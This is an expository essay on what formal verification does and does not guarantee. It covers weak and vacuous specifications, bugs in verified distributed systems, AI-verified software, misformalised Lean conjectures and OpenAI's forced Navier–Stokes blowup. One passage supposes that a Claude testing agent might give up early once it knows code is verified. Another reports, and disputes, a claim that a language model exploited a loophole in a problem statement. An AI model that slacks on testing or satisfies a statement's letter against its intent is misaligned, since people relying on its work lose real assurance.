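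Designers of proof checkers try to minimize the code that users must trust. In Lean, a short program called the kernel checks every proof, so errors elsewhere in Lean should not matter. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof they write.

A user can enlarge the trusted base, the code that must be correct for a proof to be reliable, without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an example. Lean can evaluate an expression by applying its logical definition or, faster, by compiling and running it. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two methods disagreed when the starting position was extremely large. The definition gave an empty text, and the compiled code gave the whole text. Someone using both methods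 could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel did not cause the problem. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and the list for this one included an extra entry, which meant that the proof also depended on the compiler being correct. Someone who looked only at the blue checkmarks beside the proof would have missed it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

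### Weak and vacuous specifications

Suppose a programmer writes a program to sort a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The table adds conditions one at a time, using the input 3, 1, 2.

| Condition on the output | A wrong output that still passes |
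| --- | --- |
| Ascending order | (empty list) |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Also each number as often as in the input | None |

Even the full specification allows a program that takes a century to finish.

A vacuous specification is true whatever the program does. If a precondition requires a list to be both longer than ten items and shorter than five, no input satisfies it, so the theorem holds for every program. In the same way, "if Jones is on the Moon, he pays his rent" is true in logic because Jones is not on the Moon. Such a contradiction is easy to spot in one line, but it can go unnoticed when several people add assumptions in different files.

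Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca's team studied, came with a sample program that uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it. The program should have checked that anyone who sees the message can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that if the message reads "Uploaded", the message is not blank, which is always true.

One way to detect both faults is to deliberately break the program and run the verifier again. If a sorting program still passes after someone replaces its code with "return an empty list", the specification is too weak.

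### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes, all distributed systems. In such a system, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent even when messages go missing. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

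- IronFleet includes a verified server library that uses a protocol called MultiPaxos.
- Verdi includes a verified server that uses a protocol called Raft. It also saves its data to disk and recovers after a crash.
- Chapar is a verified database that promises causal consistency, meaning that nobody sees an effect, such as a reply, without being able to see its cause.

The researchers read the code and specifications, noted what each system assumed, and looked for ways those assumptions could be false. They also built a tool that simulates awkward behaviour that networks and disks are permitted, such as delivering a message twice or saving half a file. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs.

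| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the mostly unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Of its 11 bugs, five involved communication, three involved disk operations and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

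Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user could see a reply but not the message it answered, which the theorem rules out. Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

Another of Verdi's crashes happened inside a function generated from verified code. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself once for each missing entry until it ran out of memory. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not account for memory use.

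The verification tools also had bugs. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool read the first message it received, which reported no errors, and ignored the second, which reported the crash. As a result, it approved every program, including one that asserted a false statement.

IronFleet's developers disputed whether a reported gap in its specification was a bug. IronFleet filters out repeated requests, so that a request sent twice over a bad connection takes effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca's team disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not cover repeated requests. They added a comment to the code saying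 so. Whether the omission counts as a bug depends on what the library's users expect.

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, which is at least as important as the 16 bugs they did find. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more features. The sample also suggests a limit to what verifying a protocol can achieve, because only about 2% of the reported bugs were in protocols. Data storage and management tools, which nobody had verified in the three prototypes, accounted for 70%.

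Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good result to redundancy. A verified component fails only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools have a gap in the same place, while in the shim layer one mistake is enough. The team used these bugs to build a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16, though this does not show how well it would find new ones. They did not search the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so those parts may have bugs missing from the count.

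### A secure handshake and a reused key

A proof's scope can also seem natural but leave out something that matters. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, for many years the standard security scheme, it exchanges four messages with the access point. These confirm that both know the password and let them agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

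In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could read some of the traffic. Their attack did not contradict the 2005 theorems, because the attacker never learned the key. It exploited the next step, in which the device installs the key by passing it to the software that encrypts data.

Wi-Fi encryption software numbers each packet of data and combines the number with the key. It is secure only if it never uses the same number twice with the same key. Installing a key sets the numbering back to the start. Because radio messages often get lost, the access point may resend part of the handshake, and many devices installed the same key again when they received a repeated message. An attacker who provoked this could make a device encrypt different packets with the same number and key, which can reveal their contents.

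The model in the 2005 proof had no event for installing a key, so it could not be used to check how often a key was installed. Other cryptographers had separately proved the encryption method secure on the condition that packet numbers never repeat. Both proofs were correct, but neither showed that the protocol met this condition. Changhua He and colleagues wrote the 2005 proof by hand, but an automated proof checker would have accepted it too.

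Manufacturers fixed the fault with updates that let a device install a given key only once. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger, who already knew which detail mattered, used an automated prover to analyse a model that included key installation and packet numbers. They proved that the repaired design resists this kind of attack.

### Programs verified by language models

Until recently, experts took years to prove a substantial program correct. As of 2026, language models have greatly reduced the effort, which makes it easier to see what such proofs do not cover.

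One example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presents its main theorem: if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. This guarantee is useful, but two programs that only copied the data would also satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip produced, whereas an attacker can send any file. Other proofs in the project fill part of this gap by covering the compression format and the checksums that detect damaged data.

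In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer who blogs as kirancodes describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't learn it was verified and give up early. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found two bugs around lean-zip's own code but no memory errors in it.

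The first bug was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. That code reserved as much memory as the content size recorded in the file, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, it reserved 24 + n bytes. But on a 64-bit computer, these numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for the largest possible n the sum came to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but could write far more data into them. Whoever wrote that line probably assumed that 24 + n is always larger than n, as it is in ordinary arithmetic.

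The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it may not be due entirely to the theorems. Lean's design prevents most memory errors, even in programs without proofs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 test programs, every input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program compiled for a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves, and a fixed amount of memory.

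Because the proofs concern the compiled program, a faulty compiler can't undermine them. However, most phones and laptops do not have RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled program. Memory errors usually come from the source code, which is the same everywhere, so the proofs are strong evidence about those devices, but not proof. The proofs also don't cover any function that the tests do not call. A library that calculates the wrong answer without crashing still passes, unless one of its internal checks catches the error.

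*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal, tries to provide something closer to what was missing for Wi-Fi by connecting security properties of Signal's protocol to the machine code that implements it. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean checks the proof, so nobody needs to read it, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules it rests on. Reading those lines carefully would be a serious task for a team of experts, and a mistake in them could make the proof irrelevant.

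### Specifications written by language models

When models write both the program and the proof, people may want them to write the specification too. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They asked models to turn the English descriptions of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, into specifications for Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. They then ran each specification on known correct and incorrect cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs.

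A simpler problem illustrates the possible errors. The task is to return the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or −1 if k is not there.

| Error | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition too strict | Excludes lists with repeated numbers | A program that fails on those lists can pass |
| Precondition too loose | Allows unsorted lists | A correct program can fail |
| Postcondition too strict | Does not allow −1 | A correct program can fail |
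| Postcondition too loose | Allows any position of k | A wrong program can pass |

Errors that make a correct program fail verification are annoying, but somebody will notice them. The other two kinds of error let the proof succeed and create a false sense of security.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models managed 51% to 58%, and open models 21% to 26%. Newer models would probably do better. Agarwal and colleagues found that models often failed to specify problems they could solve. When the researchers asked a language model to judge the specifications instead of running them, it missed 26% of the failures.

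People also find it difficult to write correct specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written specification. To score, a model must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the human one. Three AI systems often failed at this because the human specification was wrong. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every one. Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, and in 4 cases other defects made the task impossible.

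The human specifications tended to be too weak, for example by not restricting what a program does with invalid inputs. The scoring method was also flawed because it counted two specifications as equivalent if each was so contradictory that no program could meet it.

Sosso and colleagues report that the best system wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, which is higher than the scores on Verus-SpecGym. But CLEVER's problems are easier, and this figure counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. It also relies largely on the AI systems' own judgement, though the researchers inspected the results. In the Verus-SpecGym study, a model used as a judge missed a quarter of the failures, so that study's test-based figures are more reliable. Neither study supports accepting a specification only because one person or model thinks it looks right.

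### Whether anyone can prove a program correct

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that in October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising Moon, which its designers had not considered. Smith argued that programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof that the program meets its specification therefore doesn't show that the model is accurate. Designers who left the Moon out of their model would have left it out of the specification too, and they could still have proved the program correct.

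In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can establish how a physical process behaves. He concluded that verification could never guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

Ten prominent computer scientists signed an angry letter to the journal that had published him. They said he had refuted a claim nobody made, since people in the field knew that their proofs depended on assumptions about hardware. The logician Jon Barwise replied more patiently in 1989 that his argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also reasoning about a model, and few people think that makes the calculation worthless.

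Barwise's reply seems right, but the ten signatories were too confident that everyone understood the limits of proof. The British Ministry of Defence had developed the Viper microprocessor for safety-critical uses and promoted it as proven. Avra Cohn, who worked on the proof, warned in 1989 that logical reasoning does not apply to a physical chip or to a designer's intentions. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed the design, sued the ministry for exaggerating how much of it had been proved. The company went out of business before the court ruled.

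The confusion persists. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. The 2025 announcement promised to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips", components of the system. Gunton describes the result as strong security properties for certain parts.

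The gaps the two philosophers identified need different responses. Engineers can narrow Fetzer's by proving things about the compiled program and then about the processor's design, as the work on Signal and the 123 libraries has begun to do. They can measure the remaining chance that a physical chip misbehaves. More proofs of this kind would not have added the Moon to the radar's model, or key installation to the model of the Wi-Fi handshake.

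### What verification improves

The practical case for verification is that people look for bugs in verified code and don't find them. Besides the eight months without a protocol bug, the best evidence comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in CompCert, a verified compiler, but kirancodes notes that they were all in its unverified parts. According to MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the work of Fonseca's team, unverified systems probably have shim-layer bugs too, so verification removes other bugs without adding these.

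It is less clear that writing a formal specification improves people's idea of what they want. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that formalising forces people and models to reason explicitly about assumptions. It mentions Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, who used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes. The Russian news site OpenNET reports that the work on 123 libraries exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

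Those were mostly faults in code. The specifications for the 123 libraries came automatically from existing tests, so nobody had to reconsider what the libraries were for. The faults in requirements were found when a second person used or compared the specification. Outsiders made IronFleet's omission obvious by combining its specification with that of a simple counter and proving that a single request could change the count to any value. MIT's notes recommend this approach and describe another case, in which the specification of a verified file system did not match what some users expected from a command that saves data.

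Generating more specifications is a poor substitute for asking somebody. Sosso and colleagues had Claude write out every reasonable reading of the CLEVER problems where its guided attempt had not matched the human specification, which produced 290 candidates for 105 problems. Among the 80 problems whose human specification was sound, Claude had matched 61 before this step and 65 after it.

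## Mathematical problems stated formally: Lean conjectures and the Navier–Stokes prize

Hidden assumptions occur even in mathematics, although mathematicians word their problems far more precisely than customers describe the software they want, and the truth of a theorem does not depend on sensors, drivers or judges. People who rewrite open problems in Lean, the language and proof checker behind lean-zip, find these assumptions often enough to have classified them, which suggests that loose wording is not the only cause.

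### Open problems in Lean

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, maintained by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. It contains 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved problems, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as tests of definitions. Almost half of the statements come from erdosproblems.com, a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős asked or liked. Each open problem is a Lean theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. To solve it, a person or program has to replace "sorry" with a proof that Lean accepts.

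A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not capture what its author meant. Lean cannot detect one, just as it cannot detect a faulty program specification. If a theorem already has a proof on paper, anyone formalising it will often get stuck where the statement is wrong. An open problem has no proof, so a mistake in its statement can go unnoticed until somebody solves the wrong problem.

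Contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations so far. The maintainers sort them into three levels, by whether the fault lies in the translation into Lean, in details that the original text left out, or in the original text itself.

| Level | Type | What went wrong | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 | 3.1% |
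| Translation | Semantic | Lean's numbers or operations differ from the usual ones | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer dropped a condition or got the logic wrong | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text omits what experts take for granted | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contains a mathematical error | 1 | 0.3% |

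Translation errors make up 87% of the corrections, but they may be a smaller share of all the errors because they are easier to find. Anyone who knows Lean can find one by comparing the formula with the text. Finding the other kinds requires knowing the subject well enough to see that the text itself is incomplete or wrong.

### Mistakes in translation

Many semantic errors come from subtraction. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the difference of two natural numbers has to be a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the answer would be negative. The formula "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in any textbook, but the same formula is false for Lean's natural numbers, because there 3 − 5 = 0 and 3 is not 5.

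Division causes a similar problem. With natural numbers, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, so 1/2 × 2 equals 0, but with fractions 1/2 × 2 equals 1. If a problem asked solvers to complete "1/2 × 2 = ?" without specifying the kind of number, the solver's answer would determine which kind Lean used, and Lean would accept either 0 or 1. The collection therefore requires the problem's writer to specify the kind of number in advance.

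A definition can also fail because it overlooks an edge case. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are zero. The polynomial 1 + x + x² therefore has 0 as its coefficient of x³, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true.

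When a Lean statement misrepresents a problem, the error is usually in the logic. Erdős Problem 944 concerns whether graphs (sets of points with links between some of them) with certain properties exist. The Lean version took the set of points as given, so it meant that a suitable graph exists on every set of points, even a single point.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Erdős Problem 978 is about a polynomial f of degree k, with whole-number coefficients, that does not factor into simpler ones. The problem originally was whether f(n) is "(k-2)-power-free" for infinitely many n. A number is m-power-free if no prime's mth power divides it. For example, 24 is not cube-free because 2³ divides it.

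For example, the made-up polynomial f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8 has degree 5, so the question is whether infinitely many of its values are cube-free. None of them are, because every value is divisible by 8, which is 2³. Any five consecutive numbers include a multiple of 4 and another even number, so their product is a multiple of 8, and adding 8 gives another multiple of 8. The answer for this polynomial is no, for a reason unrelated to the difficulty Erdős had in mind.

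The problem's informal wording gained three conditions after several attempts to formalise it. The degree k must be more than 3 and not a power of two, and for every prime p there must be some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). The last condition excludes the example. Specialists would probably have assumed that condition without stating it, much as bankruptcy lawyers assume that a court judges each debt separately.

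In Problem 728, the fault was in the source. The task was to find, for given positive numbers ε and C, whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b had to be greater than εn, and a + b had to be greater than n + C log n. But if ε is below 1, choosing b = n and a large enough a meets these conditions and makes both products equal to a! × n!, so the first always divides the second. The corrected version restricts ε to small values and adds an upper limit on a + b, so that the sum can exceed n only by an amount comparable to log n.

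### Proof attempts as an audit

Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, on the collection to try to prove and disprove the statements. When the maintainers read the results, they mostly find misformalisations. If a program quickly settles a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, a likely explanation is that the Lean statement doesn't accurately state the original problem.

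AlphaProof helped in this way with Problem 918, which concerns colourings of infinite graphs. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and András Hajnal required that certain parts of the graph need *at most* a countably infinite number of colours. Erdős left out "at most" when he restated the problem in 1969. People noticed the difference only after AlphaProof and commenters on Bloom's website had found trivial solutions to two versions of the problem.

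AI systems now solve real open problems, so a quick solution is becoming weaker evidence of a mistake in the formal statement. The maintainers therefore inspect every proof of an open conjecture to see whether it settles the intended question.

Problem 124 shows why they need to. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, another AI prover, to prove the collection's version of the problem, which included an extra condition nobody had intended. Like a precondition that is too strict, an extra condition makes a theorem weaker. Aristotle's proof never used the condition, so the same argument works without it. If the proof had relied on the condition, Lean would still have accepted it, but the intended problem would have remained open.

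Proof attempts are a poor way to find statements that are wrong but still reasonable. The maintainers audited 100 randomly chosen statements not marked as open and found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Four were impossible to prove, three were weaker than intended, and seven differed slightly from the intended problem and were at least as hard. A prover might expose the first four by disproving them, and a suspiciously short proof might draw attention to some of the weaker ones. But a proof or disproof of the other seven would not look odd, so someone has to compare them with their sources.

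The collection also has 2,144 tests, which contributors use to check that a definition behaves as expected. A test checking that 1 + x + x² has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

Some mathematical statements have no single correct formal translation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to prove or disprove 68 conjectures. A proof is accepted only if a checker confirms that it proves exactly the Lean statement supplied, so a system can't substitute an easier one. This check doesn't help with choosing the Lean statement. For problems with several possible readings, Bloom picked the one that seemed closest to the problem's spirit.

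An earlier AI result on Problem 741 involved this difficulty. The problem uses the word "density", which means the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. To find it, one takes the share among the numbers up to N and lets N grow. For numbers that begin with the digit 1, the share keeps moving between about 11% and 56%. "Density" can reasonably mean the top of this range (upper density), the bottom (lower density), or a single value that the share must settle on (exact density). Adamczewski and Bloom report that the AI system disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version is still open.

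Writing statements in advance also removes the worry that someone adjusted a statement to fit their proof, because anyone who announces a major result can prove the collection's existing statement. *Formal Conjectures* lists several results checked in this way, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. It also lists OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Lean statement caused no difficulty in that case, but mathematicians disagree about whether the original problem was the right one.

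### Four alternatives for one prize

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an external force. The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of a small piece of fluid on the left and the forces on it on the right. The second means that as much fluid flows out of any region as flows in.

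Viscosity evens out differences in velocity. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether it always does so fast enough to keep the speed finite. If the speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time, they say the solution blows up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. A solver has to prove one of four statements. In all of them, "smooth" means that the velocity and all its derivatives have no jumps or corners.

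| Statement | Space | Claim | External force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Infinite in all directions | Every smooth start leads to a smooth solution that lasts for ever | Zero |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | Same as A | Zero |
| C | Infinite in all directions | For some smooth start and force, no such solution exists | Any smooth force that fades fast enough |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Same as C | Any smooth repeating force that fades fast enough over time |

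It would be natural to assume that C is the opposite of A. To see that it is not, let S(u₀, f) mean that a fluid with starting velocity u₀ and external force f has a smooth solution that lasts for ever and keeps its energy bounded. Then:

- A: for every u₀, S(u₀, 0) is true.
- Opposite of A: for some u₀, S(u₀, 0) is false.
- C: for some u₀ and some f, S(u₀, f) is false.

If A is false, then C is true, because zero is one of the forces that a solver may choose. But C does not imply that A is false, because the breakdown may need a nonzero force. So at least one of A and C must be true, and both may be. A web page called *The Clay Mathematics Institute Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem* summarises the official text as existence for all smooth data or "the converse", which leaves out the possibility that both are true.

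Fefferman's wording of the Navier–Stokes problem makes it easier to settle either way. Someone trying to prove that solutions exist can assume there is no external force, while someone trying to prove that they break down can choose a force that helps.

### A force that leads to infinite speed

In September 2026 OpenAI proved C and D. The main theorem in its paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound by time 1. The fluid's energy remains bounded.

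This meets each condition in C. The fluid starts at rest, which is a smooth initial state, and the force is zero outside a bounded region and after a certain time, so it satisfies any requirement on how fast it must fade. C also requires that no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. Any such solution would agree with OpenAI's flow until time 1, because a given initial state and force lead to only one smooth solution of this kind. But the speed of OpenAI's flow grows without bound as time 1 approaches, so the solution could not remain smooth at time 1. For D, one can put the flow in a box and repeat the box in every direction, because all the motion takes place in a bounded region.

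The proof constructs the force by a method that sounds like cheating. It chooses the flow first and defines the force as whatever is left over when one puts that flow into the equation. The equation then holds automatically. The hard part is making the leftover smooth, as a simpler equation for a single speed v illustrates:

dv/dt = −v + f

Suppose we want v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. The leftover force is 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite, so this attempt fails. Now replace −v with v²:

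dv/dt = v² + f

The same v needs no force, because the v² term produces all of its growth. The Navier–Stokes term (u · ∇)u also involves the velocity twice, and the proof uses it to cancel the parts of the leftover that would otherwise become infinite.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inwards and escapes along the axis. Let τ be the time left before the blowup, and let h be a fixed positive number below 1/100. The vortex's core has a width of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2−h) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h), up to constant factors. Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

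τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

The core's energy tends to zero as τ does. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about 10 times narrower and 10 times faster, so it holds about a tenth as much energy.

The vortex alone would still need an infinite force where it joins the calmer fluid around it. The proof therefore adds rapid ripples in rings around the core, and these carry momentum to where the equation requires it. A tiny external force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from the vortex. With further corrections, the remaining force stays smooth through the moment of blowup.

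OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. OpenAI assigned statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and statements C and D to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

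### Whether the force is natural

Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepts that OpenAI has settled the Clay problem, but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American) that most experts think of the problem as having no external force, and want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion.

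Diego Córdoba disagrees. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy of building a blowup with a force, and he argues that including one makes sense because every known fluid is under some external force. This is true, but gravity, the most familiar force, doesn't support his argument. In a fluid of uniform density that fills all of space, gravity adds to the pressure but doesn't affect the velocity, so the case with gravity alone is equivalent to one with no force. A propeller is a better example because it stirs the fluid.

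In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. He also said the problem has no walls because a fluid inside a container might blow up through its interaction with the container, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Silvestre's side could make the same argument against an external force. The best reply is that OpenAI's force stays finite and smooth, so it cannot directly make the fluid's speed infinite. The fluid's own motion has to do that, although the force has to guide it very precisely.

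OpenAI had explicitly assigned C and D to some of its agents, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on forced blowups for years. Even if the force is a loophole, people already knew about it, so Howlett's description of it as one that the language model found and exploited is misleading.

It also matters how special the force has to be. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) starts with any smooth flow, clears a small region of it and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup. Shrinking the blowup to a tenth of its size makes its force 1,000 times stronger, but the force then acts on a thousandth of the volume for a hundredth of the time. Its total over space and time is therefore a hundredth as large. By some measures of size, this means an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can cause a blowup. This is not true by stricter measures, which give more weight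 to short, intense pushes. Forces that cause a blowup are therefore not isolated, but ordinary stirring should not be expected to produce one.

### Why the method needs a force

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* covers any flow that shares two features with OpenAI's. Near the blowup, the flow's average around the axis grows no faster than certain limits allow, and the flow is perfectly symmetric about the axis in a small core.

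Their argument depends on the difference between smooth functions and analytic ones. An analytic function, such as a polynomial or a sine wave, is completely determined by its values in any small region. A function that is merely smooth can be exactly zero in one place and start to rise somewhere else. The argument has four steps:

1. If the force is analytic in space, so is the flow at every moment before the blowup.
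2. The flow is symmetric about the axis in the core.
3. An analytic flow that is symmetric in the core is symmetric in the whole surrounding region.
4. A symmetric flow that obeys the growth limits, under a force that stays suitably bounded, does not blow up.

Zero is an analytic function, so the argument covers a fluid with no force acting on it. The third step excludes the ripples that OpenAI's proof relies on, because they are not symmetric about the axis. The argument does not cover OpenAI's force, because that force is smooth but not analytic.

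Howlett concludes that OpenAI's result will never answer the question that mathematicians care about. That is a fair description of the construction, but the theorem by Constantin and colleagues excludes only flows that have both features, so another kind of vortex might still blow up without a force. OpenAI's agents did find an unforced blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, but that doesn't settle whether one can occur in a fluid with viscosity.

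### The official text and the goal

Fefferman expressed the mathematicians' goal as four precise statements, contributors to Formal Conjectures translated these into Lean, and OpenAI's system proved two of them. Lean checked the proof. OpenAI used Formal Conjectures' existing statement and changed only technical details such as notation, so it did not tailor the statement to its proof. Silvestre objects to Fefferman's statements themselves, so even a perfect translation into Lean would not affect the objection.

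One could call this a misformalisation at the source level, where the text is not what its author intended. That description fits Problem 728, because nobody wants to ask a question with a one-line answer. It fits the prize problem much less well, because Fefferman seems to have meant what he wrote. He set the force to zero in A and B and allowed one in C and D, probably deliberately, and he was pleased with the solution. The dispute is about whether the text was a good way to express what the field wanted to know.

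The institute also described that wider goal in its public summary of the problem, which a Chinese university reproduces as *Navier-Stokes Equation*. There it set the challenge of making "substantial progress toward a mathematical theory" of the equations, and explained that a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. By this standard OpenAI's theorem is valuable, because it shows that viscosity does not always prevent a blowup, even when the force is smooth. Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up.

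Other mathematicians have begun to make the proof easier to learn from. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) wrote a more readable version of part of it and called the original "a major advance" on the prize problem. Their November paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), simplifies both the vortex and the ripples.

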